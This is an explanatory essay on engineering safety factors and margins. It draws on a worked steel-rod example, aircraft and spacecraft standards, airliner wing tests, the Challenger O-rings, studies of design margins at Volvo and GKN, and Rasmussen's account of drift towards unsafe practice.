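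**The model may be wrong.** The formula 25A assumes that the load pulls exactly along the centre of the rod. If a round 4 cm² rod carries its load 1 mm off centre, bending raises the highest stress in the steel by about 35%, and the rod starts to yield at about 74 kN. Testing more steel samples would not reveal this. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. A search can also make model errors worse by favouring options whose safety the model overestimates.

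**Variation between copies.** Individual rods differ, even when the model is perfect and the average is known exactly. Acar and colleagues assume that a part's thickness varies by up to 3% from one aircraft to the next and that the material's strength has a standard deviation of 8%. Better tools and quality control can reduce this variation.

After a rod is accepted, rust can make it thinner, and its owner may start to hang heavier things from it. Such changes mostly make failure more likely, so they can raise the chance of failure above 50%. If the average load grows by 5%, the 4 cm² rod's chance of failure rises to 65%, while the 6 cm² rod's rises only to 0.2%. A safer design can also encourage heavier use. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later.

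### Sharp limits and gradual harm

If a rod gives way completely as soon as the load exceeds its strength, a shortfall of 1 kN does as much damage as one of 20 kN. The expected harm then depends only on how often the rod falls short, and a rod on the cutoff falls short half the time.

Exceeding the stretch limit from the previous section is less serious. A 5 cm² rod stretches by exactly 1 mm per metre under the average load, which is the most the rule allows. The load varies by about 10%, so the rod exceeds the limit half the time, but when it does, the average excess is only 0.08 mm per metre. If the rule exists to stop a door from sticking, the door might stick slightly on some days. Reducing the variation in the load is worthwhile here even for a rod on the cutoff, because halving it also halves the average excess.

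Power lines fall between these extremes. An overloaded line heats up, sags and becomes more likely to trip, or drop out of service. If several important lines trip, the whole grid can become unstable. Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, studied the grid of the US Pacific Northwest, where operators choose the cheapest mix of generator outputs that keeps every line within its rating. The usual calculation treats wind power as fixed. When Bienstock and colleagues let the output of each wind source vary with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, two lines each had a 50% chance of overload, and six others had chances of roughly 4% to 10%.

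A failure probability alone does not distinguish a small overload from a large one. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) therefore recommends a risk measure that also accounts for the size of the failure. This helps when harm grows with the size of the failure, but adds little when any failure is a disaster.

### Why not just move the cutoff?

Adding a margin m to a cutoff c has the same effect as raising the cutoff by m. Both require s(x) ≥ c + m, so they permit the same options and the search picks the same rod. If a cutoff of 100 kN gives a rod that fails half the time, one could therefore reasonably object that the cutoff was wrong, and that the designer would not need a separate margin if whoever set the cutoff had chosen 125 kN. The remaining questions are who should add the margin and how large it should be.

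Some cutoffs already contain a safety margin. Suppose a rule caps the temperature of reactor cladding at 1,204 °C and damage begins at 1,300 °C. If errors in calculated temperatures have a standard deviation of 30 °C, a plant calculated to reach exactly 1,204 °C has a 50% chance of exceeding the cap but only a 0.07% chance of reaching 1,300 °C. Adding another margin for the same errors would count them twice.

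A built-in margin can still disappear if designers aim at the cutoff. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Technical Development Document for the Final Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* explains how the agency set limits on waste water from meat and poultry plants, using long-term average discharges and factors that allow for variation. Suppose a well-run plant averages 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre and the limit is 20. The plant will seldom exceed the limit. If its owner cuts spending on treatment until the average rises to 20, the plant will exceed the limit on about half of all days, because the allowance for bad days is gone.

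Who must allow for error depends on whether the cutoff applies to the true score or the measured one. If a regulator requires only that a calculated temperature be no higher than 1,204 °C, a plant calculated to reach exactly that temperature complies, so the regulator must allow for errors in the calculation when setting the limit. If the rule applies to what actually happens, as it does when an inspector samples a plant's waste water, the designer must leave a margin.

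Often the person who sets the cutoff does not know how large the designer's errors are. Suppose one designer's rods and loads vary as described above, while another has more consistent steel and steadier loads, with standard deviations of 2% for strength and 3 kN for load. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the first designer needs an average strength of about 135 kN and the second only about 109 kN. A common cutoff of 135 kN would make the second designer add about 0.8 kg of unnecessary steel per metre, while lowering it to 109 kN would leave the first designer's rods with a 25% chance of failure. US regulations similarly require every aircraft maker to use the same load factor of 1.5, although Acar and colleagues note that the error in calculating loads differs from one company to another.

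A standard allowance can also be wrong for the reliability a designer wants. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) examines a part under tension whose designer uses an "A-basis" strength, a deliberately low value that at least 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. The part was stronger than necessary when the target was 99% reliability, but when the target was a 1 in 10 million chance of failure, the actual chance was orders of magnitude higher.

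## Factors of safety

Engineers usually leave room for error by multiplying the expected load by a number, the factor of safety, before comparing the result with the structure's strength. According to Hansson, people have probably always built with extra strength, but numerical factors date only from the second half of the 19th century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of mechanics. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

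### Limit load, ultimate load and margin of safety

The limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the required factor of safety, and the structure must bear it without breaking. These definitions come from NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014), which also gives a formula for the margin of safety:

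margin of safety = strength / (required factor × limit load) − 1.

The achieved factor is the structure's strength divided by its limit load, and it can be higher or lower than the required one. Su (1961), in *Philosophical Aspects of Structural Design*, calls it the available factor.

Suppose the designer of the steel rod treats the average load of 100 kN as the limit load and must use a factor of 1.5. The ultimate load is then 150 kN, and the lightest permitted rod has a cross-section of 6 cm².

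| Cross-section A (cm²) | Strength (kN) | Achieved factor | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 100 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| 5.0 | 125 | 1.25 | −0.17 |
| 6.0 | 150 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7.2 | 180 | 1.8 | 0.20 |

A margin of safety of zero means the rod meets the requirement exactly. There is still a gap of 50 kN between its strength and the average load, and it fails only about 0.07% of the time. The 5 cm² rod has a negative margin of safety, even though it holds its load 96% of the time.

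The protection a factor of safety gives depends on which load it multiplies. Aerospace engineers apply it to the greatest load they expect rather than the average, which the rod's load exceeds half the time. If the designer sets the limit load at 120 kN, two standard deviations above the average, the same factor of 1.5 requires 180 kN of strength, or 7.2 cm² of steel. This lowers the chance of failure from 0.07% to about 1 in 400,000.

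A factor of safety also depends on what counts as failure. The rod's strength is the load at which it yields, while the best-known factors for aircraft and spacecraft are based on the load at which the structure breaks. For metal spacecraft structures, NASA requires a factor of at least 1.4 against breaking. The factor against yielding is 1.0 if engineers test a separate copy, and 1.25 if they test the hardware that will fly, since the test must not damage it. Glass on uncrewed missions needs a factor of 3 against breaking, or 5 if it is unpressurized and untested.

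### The history of 1.5

The factor of 1.5 that US regulations require for airliners has no single origin, according to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. In the 1920s, American designers worked with a nominal factor of 2 and could not accurately predict the loads that air puts on a wing. The US Air Corps introduced the factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Until then, different types of aircraft had used different load factors. With a single number, the Air Corps could hold them all to the same standard.

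*The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that nobody could justify the factor of 1.5 statistically at the time. The main support for it was that existing aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. The Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails when it began using 24ST, an aluminium alloy that breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it yields. That timing is evidence against some engineers' belief that the factor comes from the alloy, as is the fact that the same ratio for other aircraft materials ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

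The safety record of those early aircraft showed that a factor of 1.5 was enough with the design methods of the time. If those methods overestimated loads or underestimated strength, the aircraft had hidden strength beyond the factor. More exact methods would remove that hidden strength while the required factor stayed at 1.5.

The spacecraft factor of 1.4 began with the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned US spaceplane. To save weight, its engineers combined a factor of 1.4 against breaking with 1.1 against yielding. NASA later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1 for its programmes. To make up for the lower factor, engineers worked harder to keep loads down, for example by updating a rocket's software on launch day to suit the conditions.

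Zipay and colleagues argue that lowering the factor saves less weight than people expect. They use a formula from a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight grows with the factor raised to the power 0.604. To illustrate the risk, they assume that loads follow a normal distribution, the limit load lies some number of standard deviations from the mean, and every airframe breaks at exactly the ultimate load. The table applies their method with a mean load of zero and a limit load of three standard deviations.

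| Factor | Structural weight saved | Breaking load (standard deviations) | Chance that a load exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 4.5 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 1.4 | 4% | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 3.75 | 1 in 11,000 |

In a model where loads follow a normal curve, lowering the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.25 makes a fatal overload about 26 times as likely. That figure depends heavily on the normal curve, which may describe rare loads badly. The model also assumes that the designers left no strength beyond the requirement, as one would expect if they minimized weight.

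### What the factor covers

According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor of safety is meant to cover only loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Overloads are rare but do happen. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence that considerably exceeded its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 survived a fall of 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, during which forces reached 5 g (five times normal gravity).

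Zipay and colleagues say that the factor of safety is not meant to cover analysis errors, poor design, variation in material strength, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes. It may happen to save an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, but engineers are supposed to deal with each of these problems separately. For example, they use strength values that already allow for weak batches of metal, and they inspect finished parts.

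Hansson reports a much wider list from standard accounts of structural mechanics, in which safety factors compensate for higher loads and worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how the structure fails, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Zipay and colleagues accept the first of these and rule out most of the others.

Extra steel can help against errors in the analysis. With its load 1 mm off centre, the 4 cm² rod yields at about 74 kN and fails 99% of the time. A 6 cm² rod with the same error yields at about 116 kN and fails 12% of the time. That is far more often than the designer intended, but the factor of safety has prevented most of the failures.

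Zipay and colleagues nevertheless have a good reason for their narrow list. Suppose the analyst slightly overestimates the 6 cm² rod's strength, the supplier delivers slightly weak steel and a machinist drills a hole in the wrong place. If each mistake reduces the strength by 10%, one mistake leaves the rod with 135 kN, enough for a load of 120 kN. All three leave it with 109 kN (150 × 0.9³), and the same load breaks it, even though each person could have reasoned that a factor of 1.5 left plenty of room.

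The two lists can therefore serve different purposes. Hansson's list gives a reason for having a factor of safety, which is that engineers cannot be sure they have found every error. The narrower list is meant to keep engineers working on a particular aircraft from using the factor as an excuse for errors they could find.

A large factor can also lead people to skip other precautions. Some spacecraft engineers came to believe that a structure with a factor of 2 did not need testing. Zipay and colleagues trace this belief to a few special cases, including military payloads that had already passed full tests and needed small changes before they could fly on the space shuttle. NASA warns that a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping a test. A structure designed with a factor of 2 may still be too weak if the designer has misunderstood which parts carry the load.

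### Separate factors for loads, materials and people

A single factor does not show how much of the allowance is for the load and how much for the material. Structural engineers often use partial factors instead. In the simplest version that Clausen and Cantwell describe, a structure passes if

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R,

where S is the load, R is the strength, and the two partial factors γ_S and γ_R are each at least 1. S and R are usually cautious values. A typical choice for S is a load that is higher than 95% of loads, and for R a strength that only 5% of structures fall below. The partial factors can depend on errors in measurements and models, and on how many people will be in or near the structure.

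The rod's cautious load is about 116 kN, and its cautious strength is about 21.7 kN/cm². With partial factors of 1.2 for the load and 1.1 for the strength, the rod needs 7.1 cm² of steel. This gives it an average strength of 177 kN, which is 1.77 times the average load.

Suppose the load's standard deviation doubles to 20 kN and the strength's rises from 8% to 15%. The cautious load value rises and the cautious strength value falls, so the same partial factors now require 9.3 cm², and the rod fails about 0.05% of the time. A fixed factor of 1.77 on the averages would still require only 7.1 cm², and the rod would fail about 1% of the time. The partial factors work better here because the cautious values account for the extra variation, provided that someone has measured it.

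Toxicologists divide a dose instead of multiplying a load. They start with the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals, known as the NOAEL, and calculate a reference dose that is unlikely to put people at appreciable risk:

reference dose = NOAEL / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M).

- **U_A** allows for differences between animals and people. A common value is 10.
- **U_H** protects people who are unusually sensitive, such as pregnant women. It is also commonly 10.
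- **U_S** applies when a short study has to stand in for long-term exposure, and is normally below 10.
- **U_D** allows for missing data, such as possible effects that nobody has studied. It ranges from 1 to 100.
- **M** leaves room for expert judgement and is normally below 10.

If rats show no harm at 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in a 90-day study, and the five factors are 10, 10, 3, 1 and 1, the reference dose is 60/300, or 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day. Multiplying the factors is cautious because, if each one covers a near-worst case for one source of uncertainty, the product covers a chemical for which all those near-worst cases occur together.

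Clausen and Cantwell point out that these factors sometimes ought to grow as toxicologists learn more, because new research may show that people are much more sensitive to a substance than rats are. The method also assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. This is reasonable for most poisons but wrong for vitamins, since too little of a vitamin is also harmful.

A manufacturer that benefits from using more of a chemical has a reason to go right up to the reference dose, just as the rod's designer goes down to 6 cm². At that dose, any protection comes from the factors in the formula.

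### Factors or probabilities?

The 6 cm² rod's 0.07% chance of failure depends on how much the load and the strength vary. With larger standard deviations, 20 kN for the load and 15% for the strength, the same rod fails about 5% of the time, or 70 times as often, although its factor of safety is still 1.5.

The main argument for replacing safety factors with probabilities is that strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it means much to an engineer. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* makes this argument and concludes that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

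Freudenthal and Payne (1964), in *The Structural Reliability of Airframes*, tried to calculate the probability of structural failure for real aircraft. They combined records of gusts and manoeuvres with strength tests on 170 specimens, including wing panels and larger structures. Strength had a standard deviation of about 5.6% of its average. Their highest calculated rates of failure under a single extreme load were about 1 in 10 million per flying hour for civil transports, 1 in 100 million for heavy bombers and 1 in 100,000 for fighters. The design loads for all these aircraft used a factor of 1.5, yet the calculated risk for a fighter was about 1,000 times that for a heavy bomber.

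Their results agreed reasonably well with the service records, which is evidence that the method can work. They also noted that aircraft that break usually have adequate strength but meet an extreme load, which supports Zipay and colleagues' emphasis on overloads.

The same data show why the probabilities are hard to estimate. The test results followed a normal curve near the average but had many more extreme values than it predicts. Freudenthal and Payne used a curve with thicker tails, the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. It gives a chance of about 1 in 230 that a structure is at least 20% weaker than average, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for a normal curve with the same standard deviation. The t-distribution fitted the data well, but further out it implied that some structures would have no strength at all. Freudenthal and Payne therefore replaced it with another curve for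 strengths more than 20% below average, where they had no data and had to rely on physical reasoning.

Hansson objects that some dangers have no meaningful probability. Engineers cannot learn from test data how often a new material will fail in a way nobody has imagined, and the calculation may be wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who claims to have designed an unsinkable ship and calculates that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still include the lifeboats.

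A small chance that an analysis is wrong can account for most of the total chance of failure. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at 1 in a million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the structure has a 10% chance of failing. The total chance of failure is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and refining that figure would barely change the total.

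Supporters of probabilities can reply that this example uses a probability for the error. Vrouwenvelder (2014) argues in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities express degrees of belief, should in principle handle every kind of uncertainty, but adds that engineers in practice still use simplified calculations and other safeguards, such as designing structures to be robust. However, nobody knows whether the chance of a bad analysis is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, and the result depends almost entirely on which figure one guesses.

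Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They find probabilities particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but say that most applications involve too much uncertainty for the calculated probability of failure to be objective. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned meaningful probabilities. An earlier proposal, *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969), combined an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" that left room for judgement. NASA has kept fixed factors as its standard because, it says, experience has shown them to be adequate, and it approves probabilistic criteria only case by case.

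Combining the methods seems right because each can partly correct the other's weakness. A fixed factor ignores differences that engineers can measure, such as the difference between the steady load and the variable load on the 6 cm² rod. A calculated probability leaves out errors that engineers have not thought of. But the need to protect against unknown dangers does not determine how large a factor should be. The factor of 1.5 for aircraft rests on experience, which is a rough kind of statistics. Designers can also work backwards from a target chance of failure to the margin they need, but the same doubts about rare events apply.

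### Airliners tested to destruction

A factor of safety raises the cutoff, and a designer who minimizes weight then stops at the higher cutoff. Freudenthal and Payne saw this in aircraft, where the load that broke an airframe in manufacturers' tests usually exceeded the ultimate load by only "a negligible margin".

Three later tests also ended close to 1.5 times the limit load.

| Structure | Year of test | Broke at (times limit load) | Met the requirement? |
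|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 wing | 1995 | 1.54 | yes |
| Airbus A380 wing | 2006 | 1.45 to 1.5 | no |
| Boeing 777X fuselage | 2019 | 1.48 | no |

The figure for the 777 comes from Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. According to Aviation Week, the wings passed the required 150% and then snapped at about the load engineers had forecast. The wing needed no strengthening and was only about 3% stronger than the rule required.

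The A380's wings cracked between the engines during testing, when the tips were more than 24 feet above their normal position. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, as saying that calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load". He said Airbus had run a weight-saving programme and "played the game to achieve ultimate load". Ingenia's *Supersize Wings* reports that engineers used new materials and design optimization to take several tonnes out of the wing. This is unusually direct evidence that a manufacturer aimed for the cutoff.

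Garcia at first expected that production aircraft would need "essentially no modifications". Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus then began adding a strengthening package to finished wings and redesigning the parts for later ones. European regulators approved this approach. According to Flight International, Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder EADS, ruled out repeating the test. The aircraft later received its certificate under the same strength rules as other airliners.

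The 777X failed underneath the fuselage, just behind the wing, where the test squeezed the aluminium skin until it buckled. The rupture tore up the side of the fuselage and blew out a passenger door. Boeing had raised the cabin pressure above its normal level, which the rules did not usually require for this test. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* reported that Boeing would almost certainly not have to repeat the test. The company was expected to reinforce the weak area and show by analysis that this was enough. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows analysis in place of a test only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown analysis to be reliable.

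The A380 wing failed the requirement, but it still held at least 45% more than the greatest load Airbus expected in service, so most of the gap between normal use and breaking remained. The safety factor had made up for a small design error, whether or not anyone intended it to.

However, small errors greatly affect the chance of passing the test. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) says that calculations predicted the A380 wing's breaking load to within 3%. If such predictions have a standard deviation of 3%, a manufacturer that aims at exactly 1.5 has an even chance of failing. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to aim at about 1.58. A single failed test also cannot show whether the design is weak or only the tested copy. The shortfalls of the A380 and 777X were smaller than the 5.6% standard deviation that Freudenthal and Payne found among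 older structures.

These three tests are not a representative sample, because tests attract attention when something breaks unexpectedly or a manufacturer wants to publicize a success. Other structures have turned out much stronger or weaker. *A340-600 wing completes UK structural test programme* (2002) reports that a section of the Airbus A340-500/600 wing took nearly twice its limit load. On the Boeing 787, layers of material at the joint between wing and fuselage began to separate well below 150% of limit load, and Aerospace Testing International reports that Boeing's models had not predicted this.

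Many tests cannot reveal surplus strength because they stop at the required load. *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test* (Fredericks, 2014) describes how Airbus loaded the A350's wing to 1.5 times the limit load in 2013. Boeing also stopped its test of the complete 787 at 1.5, partly because broken composite wings could release harmful fibres. Wings that break at 1.51 times the limit load and wings that break at 1.9 would both pass these tests.

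Designers can also save weight without changing the factor. Zipay and colleagues recommend tighter manufacturing tolerances, computer optimization and materials selected for high strength. They also advise against routinely adding further "uncertainty factors", which are separate from allowances for growth during a project. Suppose the rod's designer has been using a cautious strength of 20.3 kN per square centimetre, which 99% of the steel exceeds. A factor of 1.5 then requires 7.4 cm² of steel. If tests show that one batch really bears 25 kN per square centimetre, 6 cm² is enough. This reduction is reasonable if the tests are reliable, because the designer has replaced a cautious assumption with knowledge. If they are not, the rod has lost a fifth of its steel without any change in the calculated margin of safety, which is zero in both cases.

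### The Challenger O-rings

An achieved factor can also be meaningless if engineers calculate it from the wrong quantity. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In experiments, a ring had not failed until it was cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

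The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He compared the joint to a bridge. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage, and the extra strength allows for heavier loads or hidden flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has already failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

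Dividing the fatal depth by the observed depth gives three, but the observed depth was not a limit load. A limit load is the largest load engineers expect over the life of a structure, and estimating it requires some understanding of what causes the load. The officials had a measurement from one flight and did not understand why erosion was deeper on some flights than on others. Their calculation did not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

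## Design margins and how they are used up

A factor of safety protects a structure in use, but the requirements can change while engineers are still designing it. A client may ask for the rod to carry 110 kN instead of 100 kN, or a neighbouring part may turn out heavier than planned. Engineers also keep spare capacity for these changes, and they often call both this and the factor of safety "margin".

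*Safety Margins and Design Margins* (Eckert and Isaksson, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of margin. Safety margins cover uncertainty about how people will use a product, and companies typically write them into the requirements. Design margins cover uncertainty in the design process, such as changed requirements. Suppose a rod is meant to carry 100 kN, but owners may overload it by 20%. A requirement of 120 kN then includes a safety margin of 20 kN. If the designer makes the rod strong enough for 130 kN in case the requirement rises, the extra 10 kN is a design margin.

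In *Design margins*, Eckert, Isaksson and Earl also divide margins into buffer, which covers uncertainty, and excess, which is any remaining capacity. Suppose the rod can bear 150 kN and must bear 120 kN, but the designer thinks the requirement could rise by up to 20 kN. The rod then has 20 kN of buffer and 10 kN of excess. Once the client fixes the requirement at 120 kN, the buffer becomes excess, and the designer can remove all 30 kN or use it for something else.

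### Trucks and jet engines

In *Design margins in industrial practice* (2020), Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues studied how Volvo's truck engineers used margins between 2013 and 2018. They interviewed specialists in areas such as suspension, cooling and product planning, then checked their findings with engineers at GKN Aerospace, which makes parts for jet engines. At Volvo, several groups added margins for different reasons.

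| Who added the margin | What they added | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Product planners | Room for growth, such as a wiring harness with about a third of its connections unused | Future generations of trucks |
| Requirements engineers | Safety factors in the target values | Overloading and other misuse |
| Component designers | Spare strength or capacity | Late changes to other parts |
| Design teams | Extra space around their parts | Parts that grow or move |

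The designers knew that their target values included safety factors but not how the values had been set, so some added more margin for extreme uses. Suppose a requirements engineer allows 20% for overloading and asks for a rod that can bear 120 kN. If the designer allows another 20% for overloading, the rod has to bear 144 kN. The second allowance adds almost 1 cm² of steel, or 0.75 kg per metre, for a danger that the first already covered.

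Some of the surplus was deliberate. Volvo used two sizes of cooling fan across its trucks and chose between them for the worst case, such as a fully loaded truck climbing a mountain in great heat. In one example, the truck needed a 63 cm fan and the next suitable size was 68 cm. Brands whose trucks generally carried lighter loads used the same fans and had an even larger surplus. The larger fan weighed more, but developing another size would have cost too much.

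The designers also had good reason to protect themselves, because a part that cannot absorb a late change has to be redesigned, possibly behind schedule. One engineer said that "you are more or less stupid if you don't perform overdesign initially". The interviews show how duplication happens, but not how much weight or expense it added at Volvo. Eckert and colleagues found that engineers often had only a general sense of their own margins, so there were few figures to add up.

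The GKN engineers recognized a similar pattern, but they prepared for future engines by developing alternative designs in parallel, whereas Volvo built room for growth into the current truck. In a later study, *Managing uncertainty through margins* (2026), Brahma, Eckert and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and managers at an aerospace component maker. The company relied on inherited practices and unwritten knowledge, which the researchers say may contribute to "margin stacking", where one margin is added on top of another.

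*Uncertainties and Design Margins* (Santhosh and Raja, 2025), a master's thesis, also draws on 11 interviews at GKN. Both its authors worked on the 2026 study, so the thesis and the study probably use the same interviews. Santhosh and Raja found that engineers based margins on earlier designs and did not record their reasons in detail. A margin chosen for an old material or calculation method can therefore stay in use long after the reason for it has gone.

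### Separate factors for spacecraft

European space engineers keep several margins apart by giving each its own name. ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019), a standard from Europe's space agencies and industry, has engineers multiply the limit load by a chain of factors. For a satellite, the first three are:

- **The qualification factor, K_Q.** Engineers prove a satellite's design by testing it above the limit load, so it has to be strong enough to survive the test.
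- **The project factor, K_P.** This allows for an immature design, such as one whose weight is still changing, and for future growth.
- **The model factor, K_M.** This allows for errors in the mathematical models that predict loads and how they spread through the structure.

Together they give the design limit load, which engineers then multiply by a factor of safety. The table applies these factors to a satellite's steel rod with a limit load of 100 kN. The project factor of 1.1 is illustrative, because ECSS gives no number for it. The other values are from the standard.

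| Step | Factor | Load after this step (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit load | – | 100 |
| Qualification factor | 1.25 | 125 |
| Project factor | 1.1 (illustrative) | 137.5 |
| Model factor, typical for a new satellite | 1.2 | 165 |
| Factor of safety against yielding | 1.1 | 181.5 |

The rod needs a cross-section of 7.26 cm². Without the project and model factors it would need only 5.5 cm², so these two margins add about 1.4 kg per metre. They cover a 10% increase in the load during the project and a model that underestimates the load by a sixth.

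Joints are harder to analyse, so engineers also apply a local design factor to them, typically 1.2. With a factor of safety of 1.25 against breaking, a joint at the end of the rod must hold 165 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 247.5 kN, almost two and a half times the limit load.

The chain for launch vehicles leaves out the qualification factor and adds a "margin policy" factor. This factor covers gaps in knowledge about how the structure might fail, the combined effect of different loads, and untested areas. Its value can vary between parts of the launcher. ECSS does not set this value but requires engineers to justify the one they choose.

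Engineers can reduce the project factor as the design matures, and the model factor can fall to 1 once tests show that the model is accurate. In Eckert's terms, the test turns buffer into excess. Until then, both factors are part of the required strength, so a search for the lightest design cannot remove them, though it may remove a margin that exists only as a designer's habit.

Margins can also stack along this chain. Under ECSS, engineers work from the whole spacecraft down to its parts, using the design limit load at one level as the limit load at the next. They apply the qualification margin, K_Q, only at the top level, because applying it at three levels would multiply the load by 1.95 instead of 1.25.

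The model factor applies at every level where engineers use a predictive model. Three models with a factor of 1.2 each would multiply the load by 1.73. As with the toxicologists' factors, multiplying them is cautious if the errors are independent. Combining their logarithms as the square root of the sum of squares would then give a factor of about 1.37 for the same level of protection. The larger factor is easier to defend if all three models share a mistaken assumption.

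### How a margin disappears

*Components Margins through the Product Lifecycle* (Eckert, Earl and colleagues, 2013) describes margins as typically present at the start of a design and then eroded during development or later upgrades. Design margins are meant to be used for late changes, but a change becomes a problem when it also uses up a safety margin.

Suppose a designer expects a load of 100 kN and chooses a rod that can bear 140 kN. The designer means to keep 20 kN for late increases in the load and 20 kN for owners who overload the rod, but the drawing shows only the total. The client then raises the load to 130 kN. The rod still passes a check against the new figure, so nobody objects, but only 10 kN remains for overloading. Engineers at Volvo used "safe" both for a truck that was safe in use and for a team that was safe from late changes, and this double meaning makes the mistake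 easier to make.

People can also mistake a margin for spare capacity because nothing has gone wrong, as NASA officials did with the Challenger O-rings. Suppose a company installs ten separate 6 cm² rods, none fails, and it uses 5 cm² rods for the next ten. Each new rod is more than 50 times as likely to fail (3.9% instead of 0.07%), but there is still a 67% chance that all ten hold. If they do, the company could conclude that the thinner rods are just as good, even though a short record without failures is weak evidence of how large the margin is.

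Tests that stop at the requirement, like the A350 wing test, do not show how large a margin is either. Volvo usually tested its trucks this way because it did not want to destroy expensive prototypes. One engineer said that after a pass they could not tell whether they had a margin of 1% or 150%. Computer simulations can continue until the simulated part breaks, so Eckert and colleagues recommend testing the real product for compliance and simulating it to failure.

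Late in development, Volvo's production engineers looked for overdesigned parts to make cheaper. Removing real excess saves money, but what one team sees as excess may be another team's buffer. Suppose the requirement for a rod is 120 kN, including 20 kN for overloading, and the designer has added another 24 kN for the same reason. The production engineer sees that the rod exceeds its requirement and removes the 24 kN. Meanwhile, the requirements engineer learns that designers always allow for overloading and lowers the requirement to 100 kN. If the designer then trims the rod to match, both allowances are gone, although each person removed only what seemed to be a duplicate.

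Two teams can also plan to use the same margin. When Volvo had to fit tanks of urea, a fluid for cleaning exhaust gases, its very short trucks had no room for them in the usual place. The tank designers found empty space under the cab, but didn't know that the cab team was considering it for another purpose. Empty space does not appear on a parts list, and this space lay between two teams' areas of responsibility.

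### Rasmussen's account of drift

Margins can also shrink after a product or plant is in use. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explains this as a gradual drift in how people work. He pictures workers as free to vary their methods within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload is too great, or the work is no longer safe.

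People try small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. They learn which ones save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. An optimizer given a cutoff moves to it in similar small steps, but workers may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

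Several layers of protection can hide the drift. Suppose a safety cable backs up the steel rod. An inspector might stop checking the cable, or the owner might hang heavier loads because the cable is there. In either case, nothing happens as long as the rod holds. Neither can tell how much danger they are creating without knowing what the other is doing.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident traces the ship's poor stability to its original design, equipment added at the shipyard, overweight trucks and too many passengers. Time pressure and a change of port had also affected how the crew docked the ship. People in different organisations made these decisions, and each made sense locally as a way to save time or money. Rasmussen argues that when so many people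 are wearing away the defences, preventing the mistake that triggered an accident may only delay the accident until someone makes another mistake.

He supports this account with court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and with investigations of other shipping accidents. This evidence has a serious weakness, because it comes from cases that ended in disaster. Many companies save time and money without having a major accident, and investigators who know that an accident happened can easily see ordinary decisions as steps towards it. A fair test would follow similar companies under different amounts of pressure and measure their margins before anyone knew which would have accidents.

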